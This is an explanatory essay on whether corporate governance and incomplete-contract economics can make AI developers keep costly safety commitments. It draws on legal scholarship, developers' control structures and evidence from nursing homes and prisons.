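# Can profit-oriented corporate governance enforce AI developers' safety commitments?

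## Safety commitments and who governs an AI company

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities, hold back a model that proves too dangerous, and put safety ahead of speed. A safety commitment is a promise of this kind, to take or refrain from some action for the sake of safety. The more detailed commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and says what it will do when a model has them.

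Developers made most of their safety commitments voluntarily, and many cost little to keep. A week of testing that finds no problems is cheap, but holding back a finished model while a competitor sells its own may cost billions of dollars. The company's directors and managers must decide whether to do so. Corporate governance is the set of rules and arrangements that determines who these people are, for whose benefit they run the company, and who can remove them. In its standard form, it serves the shareholders' financial interest. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether it can also make a company keep a promise that lowers profits.

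### A precise promise and a vague one

Frontier safety frameworks contain commitments like these two, which are simplified here. In the first, the developer promises to test each new top model before release to see whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. In the second, the developer promises not to release a model with that ability until adequate safeguards are in place.

An outsider who can see the company's records can check whether it kept its promise to test before the release date. The promise leaves some room for interpretation, such as how hard the testers must try and whether they must test the version that customers receive, but a failure to test at all would be easy to recognise. The promise of adequate safeguards is harder to check because the developer, which has a product waiting to be released, ordinarily decides what counts as adequate. A critic who thinks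 the safeguards are too weak can dispute the company's judgement but can't easily show that it broke its promise.

A safety test protects the public only if the developer acts on a bad result. The developer's promise to do so is vague and leaves that decision to its own judgement.

### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company's shareholders own its stock and elect its board of directors. The directors appoint the officers who run the business day to day, such as the chief executive, and can dismiss them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that when a startup raises venture capital, the investors usually take board seats along with their shares. Through the board, they influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget, and any decision to sell the company.

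Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it is run for. In an ordinary company that means the shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, put the consequence bluntly: where a decision trades safety against profit, the norm in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, is that financial returns should prevail. (A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must instead balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.)

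In practice, directors have far more discretion than this norm suggests, because courts rarely second-guess them. Suppose a board postpones a model for three months to run more safety tests, the company loses $500 million in sales, and a shareholder sues. Under the business judgment rule, the shareholder will lose if the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome, and honestly believed they were serving the company, even if the delay was unwise.

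If the same board skipped the extra tests and released on time, the court would ask the same questions and probably reach the same answer. The rule therefore lets a board either keep an expensive promise or break it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein grant that the rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway, but add that other norms and practices, both legal and non-legal, push managers towards profit. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that the premises of this deference become contestable when directors rely on opaque algorithms that they do not fully understand and cannot meaningfully question. Courts do not defer to directors who act in bad faith, so lawsuits over neglected safety risks have to start by alleging it.

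Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to how much of the company they own, because a company can issue some shares with one vote each and others with ten. If a founder owns a tenth of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by the others, or about 53 per cent of the total. The founder can then elect the board even if the owners of the other nine tenths object.

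### What it takes to enforce a promise

Enforcing a commitment means making the company keep it, or penalizing it for breaking it, when the people in charge would rather not keep it. In March 2024, Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate governance, asked who could enforce an AI company's social purpose. He was responding to a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its mission for profit. Musk has since lost (Arroyo 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*), but Tallarita focused on why such a case is hard to bring at all.

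Tallarita wrote that it was unclear whether the "founding agreement" Musk relied on was a contract. If it was, it committed OpenAI to develop its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and the board would decide when that was. A more careful donor could have written a tighter contract that forbade, for example, selling assets to for-profit firms or giving executives stock options. But no contract can specify which chief executive to hire, when to fire them, or how to balance business against social needs in a particular case. The board must keep its discretion, so whether the company serves its purpose depends on who sits on the board and what pressures they face. Because outsiders can hardly judge a director's character, Tallarita wants outside pressure on the board as well.

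That leads him to ask who has "good reasons, economic incentives, and effective power" to enforce a promise of safe AI. He also proposes that AI developers disclose as much as listed companies do, since Musk had to guess at much of what went on inside OpenAI. Together, his question and proposal imply that enforcement requires someone who can see a breach, has the power to act on it, and wants to do so.

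Ordinary corporate governance meets all of these conditions rather well when the goal is profit. Shareholders receive audited accounts, can vote directors out or sue them, and have their own money at stake. When the goal is safety, people who meet one condition often don't meet the others. An engineer may know that the company cut a test short but have no say over the release, while a large shareholder has a say but may not know about the test and may prefer not to ask. Tallarita's own example is the nonprofit board. Usually only a state attorney general can enforce its fiduciary duties, and in Tallarita's view attorneys general are too busy and short-staffed to do so often.

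The power also has to work in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and employees objected, and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within a week, Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

Tallarita's disclosure proposal falls short for safety commitments. His list covers ownership, executive pay, dealings with related parties, financial statements, charter provisions and major contracts. These would help an outsider work out whom the directors answer to, but they would not show whether the company ran the biological-weapons test before release or what the test found. Companies constantly devise financial rewards that lead outsiders to police profit. Tallarita would like an equivalent for safety that still works after the original decision makers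 have left or changed their minds, but he acknowledges that the problem may have no solution.

### Who controls the main developers

The large developers differ in who controls them. Microsoft is a listed company with one class of common stock and no controlling owner. Google and Facebook (now Alphabet and Meta) gave their founders shares with extra votes before going public, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. In a more unusual arrangement, Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee the laboratory's most ambitious work, according to Tallarita.

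SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Musk's AI developer xAI, has taken founder control further. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a public share sale, gives holders of its ten-vote shares the right to elect a majority of the board. Musk owns about 94 per cent of those shares. Estimates of his share of all votes range from 82 per cent (Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*) to 85 per cent (Mint). Musk once told Tesla investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company but not so much that "I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Mint reports that it is nearly impossible to fire him from SpaceX without his support.

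OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body charged with protecting the company's mission choose all or most of their directors. At OpenAI, that body is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. At Anthropic, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The same filing reports that a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic has since gone public, announcing the closing of its public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz's *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

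| Developer | Form of company, late 2026 | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Shareholders, one vote per share |
| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Shareholders; the founders' shares carry extra votes |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Shareholders; founder Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry extra votes |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | Ordinary for-profit, listed | Elon Musk, with over 80% of the votes |
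| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not listed | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders' company has 50.1% of the vote for the rest |

A founder with enough votes can ignore the stock market. The other SpaceX shareholders together could not outvote Musk if he held back a profitable model on safety grounds, or if he released a dangerous one. Founder control therefore removes one source of pressure to break a safety commitment but gives nobody else the power to enforce it. The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to provide that power, though how much they have in practice is a separate question. At Anthropic, for instance, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

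### Whether private governance can do the job

On one view, profit-oriented governance poses little threat to safety commitments. If a model helps criminals or embarrasses a bank, its developer will lose customers, face lawsuits and risk regulation. Shareholders who understand this will want safety commitments kept, for the same reason that an airline's shareholders want its planes maintained. This argument has considerable merit, particularly for everyday failures that customers notice.

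Profit-oriented governance works less well for rare and very large harms, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz put Anthropic's value at its listing at roughly $1.5 trillion. If one of its models did $5 trillion of damage, shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the rest. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard AI safety as a giant example. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* highlights Anthropic's own warning to investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value.

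Another camp accepts that profit and safety will sometimes conflict and concludes that only a structure above the shareholders can make a company keep its commitments. A charter that requires directors to consider the public does little, they argue, if investors still choose the directors, whereas having a trust or nonprofit appoint them changes who makes the decision. McDonnell and Rozenshtein find this promising, and more so than benefit-corporation status alone, but they see two weaknesses. First, a board that isn't accountable to shareholders may be accountable to nobody, and may drift from its mission through self-dealing, incompetence or misjudgement. Second, a cautious developer still has to compete for capital and engineers with companies that have no such arrangement, and its caution achieves little if a rival builds the dangerous system instead. In 2024 they concluded that it was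 still unclear whether such structures work.

Others think that no private structure will be enough. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew lessons from the turmoil at OpenAI and ended by warning that even the most creative innovations in governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). Tallarita argued that once an AI system has become uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He still saw a use for good corporate governance while governments work out what to do.

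This last position depends on governments being able and willing to regulate. McDonnell and Rozenshtein give reasons to doubt this: regulators know less than the companies they oversee, those companies may capture them, developers can move abroad, and states that want AI for military purposes may not want to restrain it. The two authors would combine regulation with corporate governance by offering lighter regulation or preference in public contracts to developers that adopt stronger internal governance. Fan and Nguyen would legally require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Both proposals assume that somebody can tell a structure that restrains a company from one that only appears to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the greatest risk of these unusual structures may be that they give regulators false reassurance, so that they oversee the companies less than they should.

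## Why a safety promise cannot be fully written into a contract

The most direct way to hold a company to a promise is to write it into a contract and sue if the company breaks it. That could work for the promise to test before release, but it works badly for the promise of adequate safeguards. Economists have a well-developed theory of why.

A contract is incomplete when it leaves some future situations unsettled, or when a court could not check whether the parties kept its terms. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) asked who decides what to do in a situation that such a contract does not cover. Their simplest example is a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract has no provision for one, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it.

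Economists call this power a residual control right, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart define owning something as holding these rights over it. They note that a corporation's shareholders hold the rights as a group and delegate them to the board. So when an ordinary company makes a safety commitment and leaves part of it vague, directors elected by the shareholders decide what that part means.

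Transferring these rights has drawbacks. If the publisher buys the press, it can order the extra run, but the printer becomes an employee and has less reason to look for better ways of printing, because the publisher can take part of the gain. The publisher also can't make a binding promise to interfere only when interference is useful, since residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to specify. Investors in an AI developer have the same problem with any trust or nonprofit that can overrule them. Its trustees may intend to step in only over safety, but no contract could fully hold them to that.

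Ownership also affects the people who work for the owner. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced the owner's power to the right to exclude others from the asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both men. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than the training costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he and the chef can replace the skipper and split the 240 equally. The chef then gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

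A safety researcher at an AI developer is in a similar position to the chef. Her skills are worth much less without access to the company's unreleased models and computers, so she has reason to do work that the person who controls that access will value. If that person wants faster releases, the researcher has a motive to find faster tests.

Legal control is worth little, though, when the owner can't replace the people it depends on. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a coal mine with an indispensable manager. Someone who buys the mine gains little, because the manager can still demand a high price for cooperating. OpenAI's board had the same problem in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman but could not replace the staff who threatened to follow him.

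### A pledge to pause, word by word

Another example in Hart's lecture closely fits safety commitments. A power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to deliver it.

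A developer might pledge to pause development of any model that shows dangerous capabilities until adequate safeguards are in place. This example is illustrative and is not any developer's actual wording. The term "adequate safeguards" is as hard to define precisely as "pure coal".

A court could apply "shows dangerous capabilities" if the developer had named a test and a score. For example, a judge could check whether a model had solved 60 of 100 listed laboratory problems. But a pledge with that threshold would not cover a model that solves 58, or one that is dangerous in a way the list left out. Careful drafting could also settle what "pause" means, but the definition would have to specify whether the company may keep using the model internally, train a smaller version, or keep improving the model to build the safeguards.

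A contract cannot define "adequate" safeguards in advance. They might have to stop an amateur or a government laboratory, and the acceptable chance of disaster could be one in a thousand or one in a million. The right standard depends on what the model turns out to be able to do and on attacks that nobody has invented yet. A judge would have no independent measure for checking the managers' opinion. "In place" is almost as hard to define, because a filter that works on the day of release may fail a week later when users find a way around it.

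Courts routinely apply vague terms by comparing conduct with settled practice. To decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, for example, they ask what other surgeons do. This approach may work better for AI as safety testing matures, but there is no settled practice for the first model with a new ability. Many of the best-informed expert witnesses would also work for the defendant or its competitors.

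Tallarita has a more practical objection to detailed contracts. Heavy contractual limits on a board's discretion might be legally invalid, he argues, and no company could compete at the front of a fast-moving field if too many of its decisions were fixed in advance.

The parties could instead name someone to decide what is adequate. Venture capitalists already do something similar. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on startups, where investors often gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. The contract specifies a measurable event and who takes over, without describing the right decision for a failing company. An AI developer could likewise give an outside body control over a release once a model passes a certain test score. A court could check the score, and nobody would have to define "adequate" beforehand.

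In theory, a contract can also enforce some terms that can't be proved in court. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that if two parties both know a fact, a contract can induce them to reveal it even though no court could verify it. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces what it costs her to produce the coal. The power plant can challenge her by claiming a lower figure. She then pays a large fine to a third party and must choose whether to sell at a price halfway between the two figures. If she told the truth, she would lose money by selling, so she refuses and the plant has to pay a fine of its own. If she lied, she sells, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects her fine. Because she can foresee this, she tells the truth from the start.

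Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, and he suspects that people are not rational enough to use one. The scheme also requires both sides to know the truth, but outsiders usually don't know how dangerous an unreleased AI model is, and the developer may not know either.

All of this assumes that the developer has a contract with someone. A developer that publishes a pledge on its website has usually signed no contract with the public, and it can rewrite the pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

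### What an owner does with the gap

Leaving the open questions to the owner can do harm if the owner cares more about cost than about quality. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyzes this problem through a government's choice between running a service, such as a prison, with its own employees and paying a private contractor to run it. Either way, a contract covers the basic service, but the person running the prison can look for savings that the contract doesn't forbid, such as hiring cheaper guards.

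A private contractor spends effort e, measured in money, on finding savings. This effort saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e). The loss of quality is non-contractible, meaning that both sides can see it but neither can prove it in court. The contractor holds the residual control rights, so it can make the change without anyone's permission. It keeps the savings, pays for the effort and bears none of the damage, so it increases e until one more dollar of effort saves exactly one more dollar (c′(e) = 1). Society would be better off if the contractor stopped earlier, when the extra saving minus the extra damage equals the extra effort (c′(e) − b′(e) = 1).

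A public manager has to ask the government before changing anything, and the two bargain over how to split the saving minus the damage. In the model, each gets half if the manager is irreplaceable, but the manager gets less if a replacement could carry out some of the manager's ideas. Public managers therefore take the damage into account but have only a weak incentive to look for savings.

Suppose an AI developer spends e million dollars finding cheaper ways to meet the letter of its testing commitments, for instance by replacing outside experts with an automated test. In this invented example, the spending produces a saving of c = 20√e and causes damage to safety of b = 16√e, both also in millions of dollars. An owner who ignores the damage spends 100 and saves 200, for a profit of 100. But the damage is 160, so society loses 60. The best amount for society is only 4, which produces a net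 gain of 4. A manager who pays for the effort and receives half of the difference between the saving and the damage would spend 1, and society would gain 3.

Now suppose the same savings do far less damage, with b = 2√e. The owner still spends 100, but society gains 80, close to the maximum of 81. The weakly rewarded manager spends only 20.25, and society gains 60.75.

| Illustrative case ($ millions) | Effort e | Saving c | Damage b | Net gain to society |
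|---|---|---|---|---|
| High damage: owner | 100 | 200 | 160 | −60 |
| High damage: manager with half the net gain | 1 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| High damage: social optimum | 4 | 40 | 32 | 4 |
| Low damage: owner | 100 | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Low damage: manager with half the net gain | 20.25 | 90 | 9 | 60.75 |
| Low damage: social optimum | 81 | 180 | 18 | 81 |

(Hart and colleagues assume that damage never grows more slowly as effort rises. The square roots depart from this to keep the arithmetic simple, and the logic is the same.)

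The owner behaves the same way in both cases because it doesn't consider the damage. Whether profit-seeking control is a good idea therefore depends on how much hidden damage comes with the savings. Hart and colleagues think private companies should collect garbage, where a contractor who cuts corners does little harm. They also favour private weapons makers because, although cutting corners on weapons could be very harmful, a government can specify how a weapon must perform and then test it.

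The weapons case suggests that if researchers could turn "safe enough" into a performance test for AI that a developer couldn't game, contracts could cover much of the quality that is now hidden, and ordinary companies could reasonably supply it. Until then, regulation would run into the same difficulty as private contracts. Hart and colleagues treat a regulatory policy as another incomplete contract.

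The model also includes a second kind of effort, i, which improves quality by β(i), and private owners do better on this one. A contractor can't make money from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay extra, so the two split the gain and the contractor stops when ½β′(i) = 1. The ideal stopping point is β′(i) = 1, so the contractor stops too early, but a replaceable public employee receives an even smaller share and stops sooner. If β = 20√i, again using invented figures in millions, the ideal effort produces a net gain of 100. A contractor who receives half the gain produces 75, and an employee who receives a quarter produces 43.75.

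This is a serious argument for leaving safety research to private developers, which may invent better safeguards than a cautious public body would. But in the model, the government pays for the improvement. If a developer finds a better way to stop its AI from helping with biological weapons, most of the people this protects are not its customers and will not pay for it.

The argument for requiring someone who counts the public's losses to approve any cost-cutting depends on that person being faithful to the public. In the model the approver is a government official, but the arithmetic would be the same for a trust with a veto. When Hart and colleagues drop the assumption that the official is faithful, they find that a politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, while one who rewards public-sector unions with jobs will privatise too little. Trustees who are lazy or too friendly with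 management could fail in similar ways.

In Hart and colleagues' example, a government that controls its nuclear weapons can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason. If a private company owned the weapons, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and they warn that "this might be too late". A lawsuit over a broken safety commitment would have the same weakness, since the clearest evidence of a breach might be the harm itself.

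### Giving up the profit

A company's founder can also weaken the motive to cut quality by giving up the right to the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* why even a selfish founder would do that. In their model, customers pay before the founder chooses the quality. Cutting quality saves money but damages the founder's reputation or troubles their conscience.

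The owner of an ordinary company can keep every dollar saved by skimping on quality, but the law bars a nonprofit from distributing profits to the people who control it. A nonprofit's founder can enjoy the savings only through perks such as better offices and longer holidays, which are worth less than cash. Suppose a dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to the founder, and withholding one unit of quality costs either kind of entrepreneur $10 in reputation. The for-profit owner will improve quality until the next unit costs $10 to provide. The nonprofit founder will continue until it costs $20, because saving $20 brings only $10 worth of enjoyment. Customers who understand this will pay more at the start, which can make the ban on distributing profits worthwhile for the founder.

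Glaeser and Shleifer illustrate the shirking that customers fear with Burton Weisbrod's finding that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a family signing a contract is unlikely to think to limit them.

A founder who commits to nonprofit status gains little from each dollar saved, and so will pass up harmless savings as well as harmful ones. Hart points out that the commitment can also weaken, since a nonprofit prison could use savings to raise salaries, which would restore some of the motive to make them. Glaeser and Shleifer note that the promise means little if the founder can collect the money and then convert to an ordinary company, which the law restricts but does not rule out.

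Their results imply that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because the more profitable a business is, the more its founder loses by taking the money as perquisites. This is discouraging for AI, because investors expect enormous profits from it.

Raising capital is harder still. Glaeser and Shleifer's model covers customers and donors, but a nonprofit can't sell a share of its profits, and donors are unlikely to pay for the computers that a large AI developer needs. Hart explains in his lecture why offering investors a share of the profits may not be enough either. Managers could pay themselves too much, reinvest money that investors want back, or follow a strategy the investors dislike. No contract can rule all of this out, so investors ask for votes. Tallarita expects anyone who funds an AI developer to do the same. The founders then have to share the rights that were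 meant to protect the promise, which makes possible what Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift, the gradual loss of a company's social aims under market and legal pressure.

Barring profit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to have a social purpose. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) points out that for-profit lenders such as BancoSol have expanded access to capital in developing countries. Hwang and Lund observe in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that nonprofits control companies that sell beer and sweets. Any customer can judge the quality of these products, so something other than hidden quality must explain why nonprofits control these companies. Whether such control works is a separate, long-running debate.

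### Evidence from nursing homes, hospitals and prisons

Nursing homes are a good place to test the theory because much of the care is hard to specify in advance, and frail patients can't easily complain or leave. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to US homes owned by private-equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually aim to resell them at a profit. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021) reports that such firms owned 9 per cent of skilled nursing facilities by 2015, up from less than 1 per cent ten years earlier.

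Simply comparing death rates would be misleading because private-equity firms choose which nursing homes to buy, and the homes they own tend to admit healthier patients. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of their paper, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) looked at how each home changed after its purchase, relative to changes elsewhere over the same period. To help separate the effect of the home from the effect of the patient's health, they used the distance between patients and homes, which affects which home a patient enters but should have little to do with how sick the patient is.

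With this correction, private-equity ownership raised mortality by 11 per cent, meaning that 111 patients died for every 100 who would have died otherwise. Nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and measures of patients' well-being also declined, as one would expect from owners who save money where contracts and inspectors don't stop them. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and Gupta and colleagues describe the overall effects as nuanced, with bad outcomes for a subset of patients.

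More than two thirds of US nursing homes are for-profit, according to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), so the study largely compares one kind of profit-seeking owner with another. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about profit itself than they may appear. They suggest that a stronger incentive to profit can do more damage, even in an industry that regulators already inspect. Tradeoffs adds that earlier research had found lower quality in for-profit homes than in nonprofit ones.

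The evidence from hospitals is weaker. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that some comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, including one by Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger in 1994, had trouble finding any difference in observable quality. They suggest that quality that is too hard to define for a court may also be too hard for a researcher to measure. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any study that finds no difference might have missed the quality that can't be measured. In hospitals, reputation and professional standards may do much of what ownership does elsewhere to protect quality.

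The prison evidence was thin and mixed when Hart and colleagues wrote. Tennessee's government compared one private prison with two public ones in 1995 and rated all three very highly. Yet over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state played this down because the prisons may have reported incidents differently. A survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico found better quality in the private one. Each study covered only three prisons, so neither is strong evidence.

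Prison contracts show more clearly where the gaps appear. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for accrediting prisons, some of which covered details such as the calories in meals and the time between them. But most required a prison to have a written policy on some subject without specifying what the policy should contain. The standards allowed guards to use physical force for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, but "only as a last resort". A developer's promise to release a model only with adequate safeguards similarly leaves room to interpret what counts as adequate.

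An immigration detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows that even clear contract terms need someone to enforce them. Its operator, ESMOR, won the contract by underbidding a competitor, partly by assuming lower wages. The contract specified the types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found that it could satisfy this with former warehouse guards. It broke the training requirements outright. Government officials worked on the premises, but ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and the immigration service did not use all its powers. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

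### Where AI differs

The evidence from these industries only partly applies to AI. In a nursing home, the customers are the people at risk. They or their families can ask around and choose another home, and an insurer or government that pays the bill can demand changes. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder recovers the cost of nonprofit status by charging worried customers higher prices. A bank that uses an AI model to summarise documents will pay for accuracy and privacy, but it has little reason to pay extra to stop strangers from using the model to make a weapon. Hart and colleagues show that competition can give private suppliers ideal incentives if customers can judge quality for themselves and bear the consequences, but an AI developer's customers would not bear most of the harm from a biological attack.

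The model also assumes that both sides can see how much damage a saving does, and this assumption fails for rare disasters. Gupta and colleagues could measure harm because many patients die in nursing homes every year. Suppose an AI developer saves $20 million by shortening its tests, and this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million, five times the saving. Yet 9,999 times out of 10,000 the shortcut will look sensible, and the manager who took it may well be promoted. Hart and colleagues exclude such cases from their main results by assuming that damage never grows faster than savings, although they say these cases would be easy to analyse. The case for taking the decision away from a profit-seeking owner is stronger here than for prisons, but whoever takes over the decision will also find it hard to tell a harmless shortcut from a dangerous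 one.

AI developers also compete with each other, whereas the model has a single facility that serves the government. A prison that hires good guards makes its own inmates safer whatever other prisons do. If a developer pauses a release for six months at a cost of $3 billion in sales, the public gets six months of protection only if nobody else releases a similar AI system. If a competitor releases one after a month, the protection ends then, and the developer may lose more than $3 billion because its customers can switch. Even a trust that cares only about safety would have to weigh this, and it might reasonably approve a release that it would have blocked if the developer had no rivals. Better drafting can't solve this, because a contract with one developer does not bind the others.

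## What shareholders do with a costly promise

When no contract settles whether a model is safe enough to release, the directors of an ordinary company decide, and the shareholders can replace the directors. This arrangement can still lead to safe decisions, because unsafe products cost the company money.

Suppose a developer's new model has a 10 per cent chance of leaking its business customers' files, and a leak would cost the developer $5 billion in lost contracts, fines and compensation. Another month of testing would cost $50 million and reduce the chance to 2 per cent. Testing would therefore cut the expected loss by $400 million, so a board that cares only about profit will pay for it. An insurer that covers the developer has the same reason to ask about testing, and can raise the premium if the answers are unsatisfactory. Engineers who think the company is reckless can leave for a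 competitor.

Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the business judgment rule leaves directors free to act on these reasons if they can plausibly connect safety to long-term value. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) discusses Martin Shkreli, the drug company chief executive who raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold and said that his duty to shareholders required it. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong about the law, because he could easily have refused to raise the price by arguing that the damage to the company's reputation would be disastrous, as it turned out to be.

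Weiss also points out that some dangerous decisions come from incompetence rather than greed. An outsider who joins the board to protect the public may be less tempted by profit, but usually knows less about the product and may miss a danger an insider would catch.

Investors can punish caution as well as recklessness, though. Samsung lost over $120 billion in market value because investors feared it was losing the AI race, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. Falling behind affects a company's share price quickly, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster may never show up there.

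### When a delay pays for itself

A board that maximizes profit should delay a release if:

(fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss the company itself bears) > cost of the delay

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 billion and lower the risk of a $20 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The company is worth $1.5 trillion and can't lose more than that, so the delay saves it an expected 0.005 × $1.5 trillion, or $7.5 billion. This is less than $10 billion, so the company releases the model without delay. For society, the same delay would save an expected 0.005 × $20 trillion, or $100 billion.

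Now suppose the company's owners also hold shares in banks, airlines and other businesses, and that these holdings would lose a further $3 trillion in the disaster. The owners then have $4.5 trillion at stake, so the delay saves them $22.5 billion and they would rather wait, even though they are no more public-spirited than before.

| Whose losses count | Loss in the disaster | Expected saving from the delay | Smallest fall in risk that justifies a $10bn delay |
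|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $1.5tn | $7.5bn | 0.67 percentage points |
| Its owners, including their other shares | $4.5tn | $22.5bn | 0.22 percentage points |
| Society | $20tn | $100bn | 0.05 percentage points |

If the delay lowers the risk by between 0.05 and 0.67 percentage points, society gains and the company loses. Larger fines after a disaster wouldn't change this, since the company can't pay more than it has. The example also assumes that the disaster would wipe out the company, which makes its incentive to delay as strong as possible. If it expected to lose only a third of its value, the delay would save it just $2.5 billion.

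The diversified owners are less dependable than they appear in the table. Nobody can accurately measure a half-point change in the risk of something that has never happened, and managers who want to release a model will tend to favour a lower figure. If everyone believed the delay would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points, society would still save $20 billion by waiting, but the diversified owners would save only $4.5 billion, too little to make them prefer waiting.

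Shareholders' other holdings also affect how much a delay costs them. If $6 billion of the developer's $10 billion in lost sales went to competitors that the same people own, the delay would cost them only $4 billion. But if they owned the chip makers and data centres that supply the whole race, a general slowdown could cost them much more. Hart and Zingales note that managing companies for owners with shares in many firms can prevent some failures of coordination between those firms, but may also let the firms exploit a joint monopoly without an agreement.

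### What shareholders want besides money

Diversified owners want the delay because it protects their wealth. Hart and Zingales argue separately that shareholders are ordinary people who also care about things other than money. Someone who would spend $100 of her own to reduce pollution by $120 would, they suggest, want a company she partly owns to do the same. They conclude that companies should maximize shareholder welfare, which covers everything shareholders care about, including market value.

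Hart and Zingales are responding to Milton Friedman, the economist who wrote in 1970 that companies should make money and leave ethical causes to individuals and governments. They agree with him about charity, since shareholders can donate their dividends without the company's help. They disagree when a company can't separate the profit from the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who want to prevent mass killings could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient if Walmart didn't sell the magazines. A dangerous AI model seems an even clearer case, because shareholders' donations can't undo a biological attack carried out with its help.

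In their model, a company chooses between a clean action, which harms nobody, and a dirty action, which makes more profit but does damage d to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who ignores it, and 1, for someone who minds it as much as an equal loss of profit. A shareholder votes for the clean action if:

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d

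Hart and Zingales give an example in which the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution damage. A shareholder will vote for the clean action only if λ, the weight they put on that damage relative to profit, is above 50/60, which would take an unusually conscientious person.

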